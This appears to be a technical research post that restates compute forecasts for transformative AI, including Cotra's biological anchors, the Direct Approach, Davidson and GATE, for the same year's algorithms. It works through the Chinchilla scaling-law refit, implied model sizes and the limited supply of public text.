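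The gain from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law is also easy to count twice, because any rate that covers 2020 to 2026 may already include it. Recalculating Cotra's estimate with the newer law and then dividing by 729 could therefore apply the same improvement twice. If that improvement is a factor of 3.7, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the remaining gain would be about 200 instead of 729. The Direct Approach already uses the newer law, so giving it a 2020 baseline would cause the same error.

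Cotra also limited how much algorithms could improve in total. She allowed two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which a yearly tripling would use up in just over four years. The three orders of magnitude she allowed for the genome and medium-horizon anchors would run out during 2026. Either her limits were too strict or the compute needed for a transformative model hasn't fallen as quickly as it has for other language models.

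If the adjustment has no limit, dividing by 729 lowers the lifetime anchor from 10^28 FLOP to about 1.4 × 10^25, less than the estimate for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 and larger successors haven't transformed the economy, so either that anchor's median was too low or the tripling doesn't apply to it. Ho's best guess of ten times a year gives a stranger result, because six years at that rate would let a developer match GPT-3 with 3 × 10^17 FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute used in Patel and Han's largest runs.

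Some forecasters expected limits to slow progress much sooner. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the Direct Approach's assumptions with those from a 2022 tournament of 169 forecasters. Epoch AI's default for the model was algorithmic progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5 times) a year, taken from a study of computer vision. The tournament's forecasts were so much lower that their 90% intervals didn't overlap with Epoch AI's 80% interval. Some participants argued that training a good image classifier may require a minimum amount of computation. Later studies favour Epoch AI's rate for recent years, but they don't show how much improvement remains.

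### Reinforcement learning and the jump in 2026

Rates of algorithmic progress based on predicting text leave out gains from reinforcement learning, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on that later stage (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

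Ho and a colleague estimated that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute, though these models also cost much more to run. The improvement seems to depend on the task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress after reasoning models arrived, but no acceleration on a machine-learning test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

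A tenfold gain from reinforcement learning would lower Cotra's and Davidson's compute requirements tenfold if it extended to the tasks that matter for transformative AI, because both define their requirements by what a model can do. The Direct Approach requires a model to reach a very low loss. Reinforcement learning doesn't help with that, although it may make the loss target less relevant.

A constant rate may also be wrong for 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models on text from OpenAI's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

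The loss depends on compute as well as methods, so its faster fall doesn't by itself show that algorithmic progress sped up. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its training runs, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the fall came from larger runs and part from improvements that a steady rate of progress would have spread over earlier years. If algorithmic efficiency did improve faster, the compute requirements for 2026 are lower than a constant rate implies.

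### Was Cotra's estimate really for 2020?

All these conversions assume that Cotra's figures describe 2020 algorithms. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's retrospective, questioned this assumption in a comment that Alexander quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's adjustment from brain to machine drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and on the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of this evidence had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

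Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this point. In his earlier review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he had described this step as estimating the training computation needed "right now". But if efficiency triples every year, the requirement falls by more than nine orders of magnitude in twenty years, so no single adjustment could be right at both the start and the end of that period.

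Schneider-Joseph described the adjustment as about 2.5 orders of magnitude. Cotra's central figures were one order of magnitude (tenfold) for running a model and three for the lifetime anchor's training, so the effect of Schneider-Joseph's objection depends on the anchor. Even if the tenfold adjustment doesn't belong to 2020, the four anchors that use a scaling law also rely on experiments and network designs from that year.

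The lifetime anchor is less closely tied to 2020, because its thousandfold increase is based only partly on the AI systems of the time. The evolution anchor is the least closely tied, since it includes no correction for 2020 algorithms. Dividing its 10^41 FLOP by the algorithmic progress made since then treats a count of worms' brain activity as if it were the compute needed to run a 2020 computer program.

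If the baseline year is wrong, there's no obvious replacement. One could leave the figures undated, which would keep Cotra's combined median at 10^35 FLOP in 2026, or treat the baseline year as another uncertain input. If algorithms improve threefold a year, each year of uncertainty about the baseline adds about half an order of magnitude of uncertainty to the estimate. Davidson and Epoch AI started from Cotra's estimates, so their figures have the same problem. The Direct Approach avoids it because its scaling law comes from models that researchers had already trained.

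### The restated medians

The table adjusts every estimate using a slow rate of algorithmic progress, 1.6 times a year, and a fast rate, 3 times a year. The slow rate is Gundlach's figure for fixed data and model size, which would be appropriate if data selection matters little in very large training runs. The fast rate is close to the usual estimate for pretraining. Neither rate includes a separate gain from reinforcement learning or a limit on total progress. Cotra's combined median is the rebuilt value, and the first two Direct Approach rows are central estimates rather than medians.

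| Estimate | Baseline | Published (FLOP) | 2023, slow | 2023, fast | 2026, slow | 2026, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime | 2020 | 10^28 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Cotra, short horizon | 2020 | 10^31 | 2.4 × 10^30 | 3.7 × 10^29 | 6.0 × 10^29 | 1.4 × 10^28 |
| Cotra, genome | 2020 | 3 × 10^33 | 7.3 × 10^32 | 1.1 × 10^32 | 1.8 × 10^32 | 4.1 × 10^30 |
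| Cotra, medium horizon | 2020 | 3 × 10^34 | 7.3 × 10^33 | 1.1 × 10^33 | 1.8 × 10^33 | 4.1 × 10^31 |
| Cotra, long horizon | 2020 | 10^38 | 2.4 × 10^37 | 3.7 × 10^36 | 6.0 × 10^36 | 1.4 × 10^35 |
| Cotra, evolution | 2020 | 10^41 | 2.4 × 10^40 | 3.7 × 10^39 | 6.0 × 10^39 | 1.4 × 10^38 |
| Cotra, combined | 2020 | 10^35 | 2.4 × 10^34 | 3.7 × 10^33 | 6.0 × 10^33 | 1.4 × 10^32 |
| Direct Approach, upper bound | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^35 | 6.9 × 10^34 | 3.7 × 10^34 | 1.7 × 10^34 | 1.4 × 10^33 |
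| Direct Approach, reduced for imitation | 2022 | 1.5 × 10^32 | 9.4 × 10^31 | 5.0 × 10^31 | 2.3 × 10^31 | 1.9 × 10^30 |
| Direct Approach, Convergence Analysis's run | 2022 | 10^36 | 6.3 × 10^35 | 3.3 × 10^35 | 1.5 × 10^35 | 1.2 × 10^34 |
| Barnett's best guess | 2023 | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 | 2.4 × 10^31 | 3.7 × 10^30 |
| Davidson, 20% of cognitive tasks | 2020 | 10^32 | 2.4 × 10^31 | 3.7 × 10^30 | 6.0 × 10^30 | 1.4 × 10^29 |
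| Davidson, all cognitive tasks | 2020 | 10^36 | 2.4 × 10^35 | 3.7 × 10^34 | 6.0 × 10^34 | 1.4 × 10^33 |
| GATE, all tasks, as documented | 2025 | 10^36.5 | 8.1 × 10^36 | 2.8 × 10^37 | 2.0 × 10^36 | 1.1 × 10^36 |
| GATE, all tasks, if the figure is Cotra's | 2020 | 10^36.5 | 7.7 × 10^35 | 1.2 × 10^35 | 1.9 × 10^35 | 4.3 × 10^33 |

Converting Cotra's six anchors to the same year's algorithms leaves the gap between the lowest and highest at 13 orders of magnitude, because all six share a baseline and are divided by the same number. Her own rates of algorithmic progress differ between anchors, but using them would narrow the gap by less than half an order of magnitude by 2026. Even if every anchor reached her limit on algorithmic progress, the medians would still range from 10^26 to 10^36 FLOP.

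When two forecasts assume algorithms from different years, restating them for the same year changes the gap between them by log₁₀ g orders of magnitude per year of difference. As published, Cotra's combined median is three orders of magnitude above Barnett's best guess. Restating both for the same year reduces the gap by between a fifth and a half, to 2.4 orders of magnitude at the slow rate and 1.6 at the fast one. At Ho's rate of ten times a year, the gap would disappear, but the results for GPT-3 and the lifetime anchor are reasons to doubt that algorithms improved that fast throughout 2020 to 2023.

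GATE's position depends on which baseline is right. Its published figure is 4.5 orders of magnitude above Barnett's. With the documented 2025 baseline, the gap grows to between 4.9 and 5.5, but with Cotra's 2020 baseline it shrinks to between 3.1 and 3.9.

Cotra's combined median and the Direct Approach's upper bound are both about 10^35 FLOP as published, but the upper bound includes two more years of algorithmic progress. With the same year's algorithms, the upper bound is between 2.8 and 10 times as high as her median.

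## Recalculating when the scaling law changes

In 2024, researchers corrected the scaling-law constants used in the Direct Approach. The correction cuts its upper bound by a factor of about 400, from above Cotra's combined median to well below it. Cotra's estimate rises when the newer scaling law replaces her data rule, because she fixes the model's size and then calculates how much data it needs.

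### Two answers about model size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to study how to divide a compute budget C between model size and data. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, leaving data to grow as only C^0.27. Larger models learned more from each token, so it was most efficient to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of models such as GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

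Hoffmann and colleagues answered the same question in three ways. They found the lowest loss any of their training runs reached at each level of compute, compared models of different sizes at nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted the formula with E, A, B, α and β. The best model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 respectively. Their projections from the first method give about 20 tokens per parameter, with a 10-trillion-parameter model needing 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP.

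Cotra had in mind a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters. Scaling GPT-3 up to that size along the 2020 trend would take about 5 × 10^12 tokens and 8 × 10^27 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same model would take 6 × 10^15 tokens and 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP, over a thousand times as much compute.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so a loss measured partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This made training on less data look less effective than it was.

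Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing the 2020 result on two datasets. They traced the discrepancy to three other causes: the computational cost of the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up period at the start of training, and optimiser settings that need to change with model size. After they corrected all three, their results agreed closely with those of Hoffmann and colleagues, and carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential.

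*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead emphasises that the 2020 study left embeddings out of its parameter counts. Embeddings are the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers, and they make up much of a small model. The 2024 paper simulated 20 small models that obeyed Hoffmann and colleagues' law, counted their parameters without embeddings, and recovered an exponent close to 0.73.

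These explanations differ in detail, but all of them support using the newer law for large models. They also show that extrapolation is risky. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from trends spanning more than six orders of magnitude, yet their advice on model size was wrong for the next generation of models.

### Correcting the Chinchilla constants

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method, the fitted formula, gave about 70 tokens per parameter for a model as large as Chinchilla, while their other two methods agreed with the 20 they used.

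Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a team that included both inventors of the Direct Approach, fitted the formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the original data, so they recovered the results of 245 training runs from the positions and colours of points on a published chart.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that the 2022 paper had rounded its constants too heavily and that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values. The program averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, so the remaining improvements were too small to keep it running. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained why the paper reported such a narrow confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

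| Constant | 2022, as printed | 2022, unrounded | 2024 refit | 2024 refit, all 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 1.89 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 463.3 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.345 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 12,530 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.452 |

The main refit leaves out five runs that had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. It gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, in line with the other two methods. The chart's colours give each loss only to within about 0.01 nats, but the refit matches the recovered data much better than the printed constants do.

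### The effect on the brain-based estimate

For 3 × 10^14 parameters, Cotra's rule gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points, about a ninth of what the newer rule of 20 per parameter gives. The gap grows with size because data scales with the parameter count to the power of 0.8 in her rule and linearly in the newer one. The two rules agree at about 4 billion parameters and differ by a factor of two at GPT-3's size.

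The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* asked what the new scaling law meant for Cotra's report. Jacob Hilton replied that a model 100,000 times larger than existing ones would need ten times more training compute than Cotra had estimated. But nostalgebraist noted that her forecast had partly allowed for this, because she had used a wide distribution for the exponent, with substantial probability on linear or faster growth.

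The size of the change depends on what counts as a data point. If each data point must still last a full horizon, the linear rule raises all three horizon anchors about ninefold, to roughly 9 × 10^31, 3 × 10^35 and 9 × 10^38 FLOP. The genome anchor falls by about 30%, because its model is small enough that the linear rule requires less data. Under the same bell-curve approximation as before, the combined median rises by a factor of five or six, to about 10^36 FLOP.

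If each data point is a single token, the calculation is ordinary language-model training:

6 × (3 × 10^14) × (6 × 10^15) ≈ 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP.

This almost equals Cotra's short-horizon median of 10^31, but the match is partly luck. Her formula's central inputs give 2 × 10^32 FLOP for that anchor, with each data point lasting 32 subjective seconds. Training on a token takes about 180 times less compute than training on one of those data points, but the model needs nine times as many tokens as data points, so the total falls by a factor of about 20. At this size, the 2024 refit gives an optimum of about 12 tokens per parameter, for a total of 7 × 10^30 FLOP, while the printed 2022 constants give more than 600, for a total of 3.5 × 10^32 FLOP.

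A discovery about training models more efficiently raises the brain-based estimate because, as nostalgebraist explained, Cotra's threshold is a model that takes as much compute to run as a brain, regardless of how well it performs. With nine times the data, a model of that size would be better than the one in her original estimate. A developer who only wanted to match the original model's loss could train one about a third as large and, under the refit, use about a quarter less compute.

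### The effect on the loss-extrapolation estimate

The Direct Approach needs an irreducible loss, or floor, but Kaplan and colleagues' formulas for language had none. Their compute trend, extended to 10^35 FLOP, predicts a loss of 0.47 nats per token, far below every value of E in the table.

Kaplan and colleagues knew the trend had to level off, and they used their formulas to estimate where. Beyond about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute trend predicted a lower loss than the slowly growing amount of training data would allow. The two formulas met at about 1.7 nats per token, which they conjectured might be the entropy of text. Hoffmann and colleagues' E was almost the same, though they used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

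Barnett and Besiroglu used the printed 2022 constants for their central case. With the same judge and text length, the target is still a divergence of 0.0044 nats per token. At the cheapest split under the 2024 refit, limited model size accounts for 0.002274 nats and limited data for 0.002162:

N = (482.01 / 0.002274)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 2.1 × 10^15 parameters,

D = (2085.43 / 0.002162)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 2.3 × 10^16 tokens,

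C = 6ND ≈ 2.8 × 10^32 FLOP.

The same calculation with each set of constants gives the following results.

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 4.1 × 10^15 | 4.7 × 10^18 | 1,150 | 1.1 × 10^35 |
| 2022, unrounded | 4.3 × 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^18 | 540 | 5.9 × 10^34 |
| 2024 refit | 2.1 × 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^16 | 11 | 2.8 × 10^32 |
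| 2024 refit, all 245 runs | 1.8 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 0.7 | 1.3 × 10^31 |

Rounding alone nearly doubled the original estimate. Putting the five excluded runs back lowers the corrected estimate by a factor of about 20.

When Convergence Analysis also tried the refit in Epoch AI's Python notebook, the median fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, rounded to the nearest order of magnitude. With the interactive model's reduction for imitation, the corrected central estimate would be about 2 × 10^30 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^32.

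Assuming the same year's algorithms, the corrected upper bound is 40 to 140 times lower than Cotra's combined median. Using the linear data rule in her formula would widen the gap by another factor of five or six. The two methods' earlier apparent agreement on about 10^35 FLOP depended on a fitting error.

### Why a small change in the exponents matters so much

The refit halves the required model size but cuts the required data by a factor of 200, so most of the change comes from the data term, B/D^β. Solving for D means raising a large number to the power 1/β, which falls from 3.57 to 2.73 when β rises from 0.28 to 0.3658. Cutting the data term tenfold therefore takes about 540 times as much data, rather than 3,700 times.

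When model size and data are scaled together, the printed constants imply that cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes about 3 million times as much compute, while the refit implies about 400,000 times as much. The refit also has a higher floor, which puts Chinchilla closer to the target. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157 nats under the refit instead of 0.247, so that loss has to fall 35-fold instead of 56-fold. The larger exponents and the higher floor each account for roughly half of the change in required compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

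The two sets of constants give similar results within the range of the experiments. For 100 billion training tokens, the floor and the data term add up to 2.03 nats with the printed constants and 2.01 with the refit. The estimates based on them differ by a factor of hundreds only after a very long extrapolation.

### How far can a scaling law reach?

The corrected central case is still almost nine orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla, and extrapolation has been tested only over much smaller ranges. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to language models with 14 million and 30 million parameters and successfully predicted the losses of models 2 to 20 times larger. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a project, Delphi, that extrapolates 300 times past its fitted range. Outside language, *Predict before you train* (2026) predicted the losses of particle-physics models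 to within 1%, for runs with up to 113 times the compute of any run in the fit.

Even that accuracy would be too low for the Direct Approach, because one percent of a loss of 1.8 nats is 0.018 nats, four times the divergence that the central case allows. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty in the exponent also matters more with every additional order of magnitude, and that uncertainty in the floor adds to it.

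Recent estimates of the exponents vary widely, partly because the exponent depends on the irreducible loss, the floor below which loss cannot fall. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out this floor can make exponents look less than half their true size. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) measured how fast loss falls with compute and got an exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one.

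The equivalent exponent for Hoffmann and colleagues' law is αβ/(α + β), which *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives for compute-optimal training. The exponent is 0.154 with the printed constants and 0.178 with the refitted ones. At an exponent of 0.065, a tenfold cut in reducible loss would take about 10^15 times as much compute, compared with 400,000 times under the refit. The studies aren't directly comparable, because the 0.065 comes from a fit with an irreducible loss of 0.99, which treats much more of the loss as reducible.

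The scaling law may also need more than one exponent. Two exponents fit the *Logarithmic-time Schedules* experiments better than one, at about 0.115 for small runs and 0.032 for large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed slight curvature in their results, which nostalgebraist read as a sign that returns to compute shrink at large scales. If returns keep shrinking, even the uncorrected estimate of 10^35 FLOP could be too little compute to reach the Direct Approach's target.

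Hoffmann and colleagues' equation adds separate terms for model size and data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the two interact, as they did in Kaplan and colleagues' equation. This formula extrapolated better than the additive one in most of the paper's tests. In one of them, its error on the most distant runs was 1.6, against 9.8 for the additive formula, though the additive formula did better in another variant.

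A scaling law's predictions also depend on which training runs it was fitted to. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used them to predict runs at other ratios. The additive formula had an average R² of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula had 0.50. The Direct Approach's central case has 1,150 tokens per parameter under the printed constants and 11 under the refit, so a law that works at only one ratio would be little help in choosing between them.

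The floor is the hardest constant to check, because no model has reached it. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that estimates of the entropy of language converge extremely slowly as texts get longer. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolated a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, while the best model it tested, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. At about 4.3 bytes per token, the difference is roughly 0.13 nats per token. That is about 30 times the Direct Approach's target, although the texts and tokens differ from Chinchilla's.

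Theory might eventually constrain the exponents without such long extrapolations. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for limited data from two measurable properties of text, one of which is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding text gets longer. A good fit is weak evidence by itself, since *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found that models trained on random walks follow power laws about as closely as models trained on language.

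Frontier laboratories have much larger training runs to test these laws on. Pachocki published losses for 13 OpenAI models, and Kaplan, the 2020 study's first author and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's curve. Both companies plotted loss against time, but refitting the scaling law would also require each model's size, training data and compute. Even then, the loss floor would remain uncertain. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki listed the unknown floor among the difficulties of using loss to set safety limits.

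## Checking the model size each estimate implies

Most of the estimates derive a compute requirement from a model size and an amount of data. We can check the estimates by comparing these figures with the sizes of the models that developers have built and the amount of text that exists.

Model size is an early input to one of the two main methods and a result of the other. Cotra sets it at about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is within the range for the number of synapses in the brain (10^14 to 10^15). Barnett and Besiroglu set the loss instead, and the size follows from the split between parameters and tokens that reaches that loss with the least compute.

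### The implied sizes

The central case of the Direct Approach, 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP, implies 4.1 × 10^15 parameters and 4.7 × 10^18 tokens with the constants Hoffmann and colleagues printed. That model is 14 times as large as Cotra's. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6N × 20N = 120N², so the same compute gives

N = √(1.1 × 10^35 / 120) ≈ 3 × 10^16 parameters,

trained on about 6 × 10^17 tokens. This model is 100 times as large as Cotra's.

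The answers differ because the fitted formula doesn't keep the ratio of tokens to parameters constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the optimal ratio, which grows in proportion to C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is training compute. With the printed constants, the exponent is 0.097, so the ratio rises twelvefold between Chinchilla's budget and 10^35 FLOP. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the figure of 20 tokens per parameter is calibrated from real training runs and doesn't follow neatly from the fitted constants.

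*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to a different collection of text and forced α and β to be equal, which keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters near 20 at every scale. Its constants put the Direct Approach's target at 1.7 × 10^15 parameters, 3.3 × 10^16 tokens and 3.4 × 10^32 FLOP, close to the result from the 2024 refit. Across these three sets of constants, the implied model size varies by a factor of only 2.4, while the implied number of tokens varies by a factor of 200.

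| Estimate | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime anchor, at 20 tokens per parameter | 10^28 | 9 × 10^12 | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| Cotra's brain-sized network, at 20 tokens per parameter | 1.1 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^14 | 6 × 10^15 |
| Barnett's best guess, at 20 tokens per parameter | 10^32 | 9 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| Direct Approach, reduced for imitation, 2022 constants | 1.5 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
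| Direct Approach, 2024 refit | 2.8 × 10^32 | 2.1 × 10^15 | 2.3 × 10^16 |
| Direct Approach, 2022 constants | 1.1 × 10^35 | 4.1 × 10^15 | 4.7 × 10^18 |
| Direct Approach, at 20 tokens per parameter | 1.1 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^17 |

The genome anchor isn't in the table because its model has only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters and each of its training samples covers years of experience rather than a token. The lifetime anchor doesn't assume a model size, so its row shows only the size that 10^28 FLOP could train. Cotra thought this anchor was most likely to be right if a model with 10^11 or 10^12 parameters were enough, which she considered quite unlikely.

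All the larger sizes rest on a long extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula predicted losses less accurately as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the test runs grew. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that they might be overestimating the best size for large budgets, so the figure of 3 × 10^16 may be too high.

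### Is a parameter like a synapse?

In a simple neural network, a parameter is a learned weight. The network multiplies an incoming number by this weight and adds the result to a running total. A synapse passes a signal from one neuron to another, and learning changes the strength of that signal. Both store what has been learned and take part in the calculation, so one is a natural stand-in for the other.

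The analogy is reasonably accurate for speed. Cotra's model performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second with 3 × 10^14 parameters, or about 33 FLOP per parameter per second. An ordinary language model that reads four words a second, the speed Cotra gives for people, processes about 5.3 tokens and performs about 11 FLOP per parameter each second. It would need 9 × 10^14 parameters to reach 10^16 FLOP per second, which is three times as many as Cotra's model has but still within the range for synapses.

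It fails badly for learning. Someone who read without a break from birth to age 32 would take in about 5 billion tokens. With 3 × 10^14 synapses, that person would get roughly a million times less text per synapse than Chinchilla got per parameter. People also learn by seeing and doing, and evolution gives them a head start, but a synapse clearly doesn't need 20 words' worth of reading to become useful. Cotra's method takes the number of connections from the brain but the amount of data per connection from machines. If brains can have so many synapses only because each one needs so little data, a machine with the same number of parameters may be a wasteful design.

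Mixture-of-experts models have two sizes that the analogy could use, because they store many more parameters than they use on any one token. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's Kimi website. It uses about 104 billion of them per token, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. GPT-3, from 2020, used all of its 175 billion parameters on each token, so K3 does less arithmetic per token than GPT-3 did.

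Matching synapses with stored parameters rather than active ones greatly lowers the compute estimate. A model with K3's proportions and 3 × 10^14 parameters in total would use 1.1 × 10^13 at a time. At reading speed it would perform about 10^14 FLOP per second, some 80 times less than Cotra's model. Training it on 20 tokens per stored parameter would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP, and on 20 tokens per active parameter only 1.5 × 10^28, compared with 1.1 × 10^31 for a network that uses every parameter. But Gundlach and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were only about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so this model would probably also be weaker than the network that uses every parameter.

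The genome anchor instead assumes one parameter per byte of DNA. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites experiments in which language models stored 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, less than the 8 bits in a byte. If a parameter can hold only 2 to 4 bits of a genome's instructions, the model would need 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Under Cotra's formula, this would raise the compute by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the three orders of magnitude of uncertainty she allowed on either side of her parameter count.

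### How large are the biggest models?

Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes. Li tried to infer them from how well the models answer questions about obscure facts. He reasoned that a fact such as the year a minor museum opened can't be deduced, so it must be stored in the parameters. He wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, tested 93 open models whose sizes are public, and fitted a line relating their scores to the logarithm of their size. Total parameter count predicted the scores better than active parameter count did.

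An early version of Li's paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”* and found two serious problems. The code changed negative scores to zero, which raised small models' scores and so inflated the size estimates for large models, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, and the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1.1 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence took the change as a sign that the method was unreliable, and didn't offer the new numbers as the true sizes. Li's later version reports only broad ranges, from a third of each estimate to three times it.

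According to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Elon Musk said in April 2026 that his company was training larger models, with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters.

Cotra's model would be 30 times as large as the bigger of those two, and the Direct Approach's would be 400 times as large. The upper end of the error range for the highest GPT-5.5 estimate is a tenth of Cotra's figure. Size alone wouldn't make either model impossible to build, though. At two bytes per parameter, K3's weights fit in the memory of about 70 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and the Direct Approach's 4.1 × 10^15 parameters would fill about 100,000 of them. 凤凰网 describes a single agreement to use about 325,000 processors. However, training takes several times as much memory as storing the weights.

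The gap in computation per second is wider than the gap in size. Running at a person's reading speed, K3 performs about 10^12 FLOP per second, a thousandth of Carlsmith's median for the brain. That is roughly equivalent to a mouse's brain on Cotra's scale, yet K3's developer advertises it for programming and office work. This suggests that her size estimate is too high for 2026 algorithms, but it is weaker evidence against the estimate she made, which was for 2020 algorithms. The evidence is weaker still because K3 hasn't transformed the economy, and because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens to work out something a person would see in a few seconds.

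Li's results suggest that storing knowledge might still require a very large model, but reasoning might not. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, open models of a given size improved by about two percentage points a month. On Li's own questions, newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size. If transforming the economy takes mostly reasoning, the required size should keep falling. The size needed to store knowledge isn't falling, but a model that can search for facts doesn't have to store them all.

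### Is there enough text?

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The lifetime anchor would need 180 trillion tokens, which is less than the 300 trillion estimate. Cotra's brain-sized network would need 20 times that estimate, the Direct Approach under the 2024 refit would need 76 times, and the original central case would need about 16,000 times.

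People couldn't write enough new text to close the largest of these gaps. Cotra puts a good typing speed at slightly more than one word a second. If all eight billion people typed at one word a second for eight hours every day, they would need about 42 years to produce 4.7 × 10^18 tokens.

Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes were almost as good as fresh text, and that the benefit of further passes eventually disappeared. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens are therefore equivalent to at most 1.2 × 10^15 fresh tokens. A larger model can make up for some missing data, but the term B/D^β limits how much. With that much text, even an infinitely large model would pass as human for only about 3,800 tokens under the 2022 constants, or 14,700 under the refit, and the Direct Approach requires 21,000.

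This is a problem for the Direct Approach, because an upper bound is supposed to be an amount of compute that would be enough. If the text doesn't exist, neither 10^35 FLOP nor any larger amount would be enough to reach the target loss by this route. Text generated by other models is a doubtful substitute, since the target is closeness to human writing and generated text carries the errors of the model that wrote it. The bound holds only if developers learn to get more from each token, or if the target is easier. With the average paper length of 5,600 tokens, for example, the refit gives 4.6 × 10^13 parameters, 6 × 10^14 tokens and 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP. Two passes over the existing stock of text would supply that many tokens.

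The shortage of text matters less for Cotra's estimates. Her data points are stretches of experience, which could come from video, games, simulated offices or real work, so the shortage rules out only the version of her model that learns by reading.

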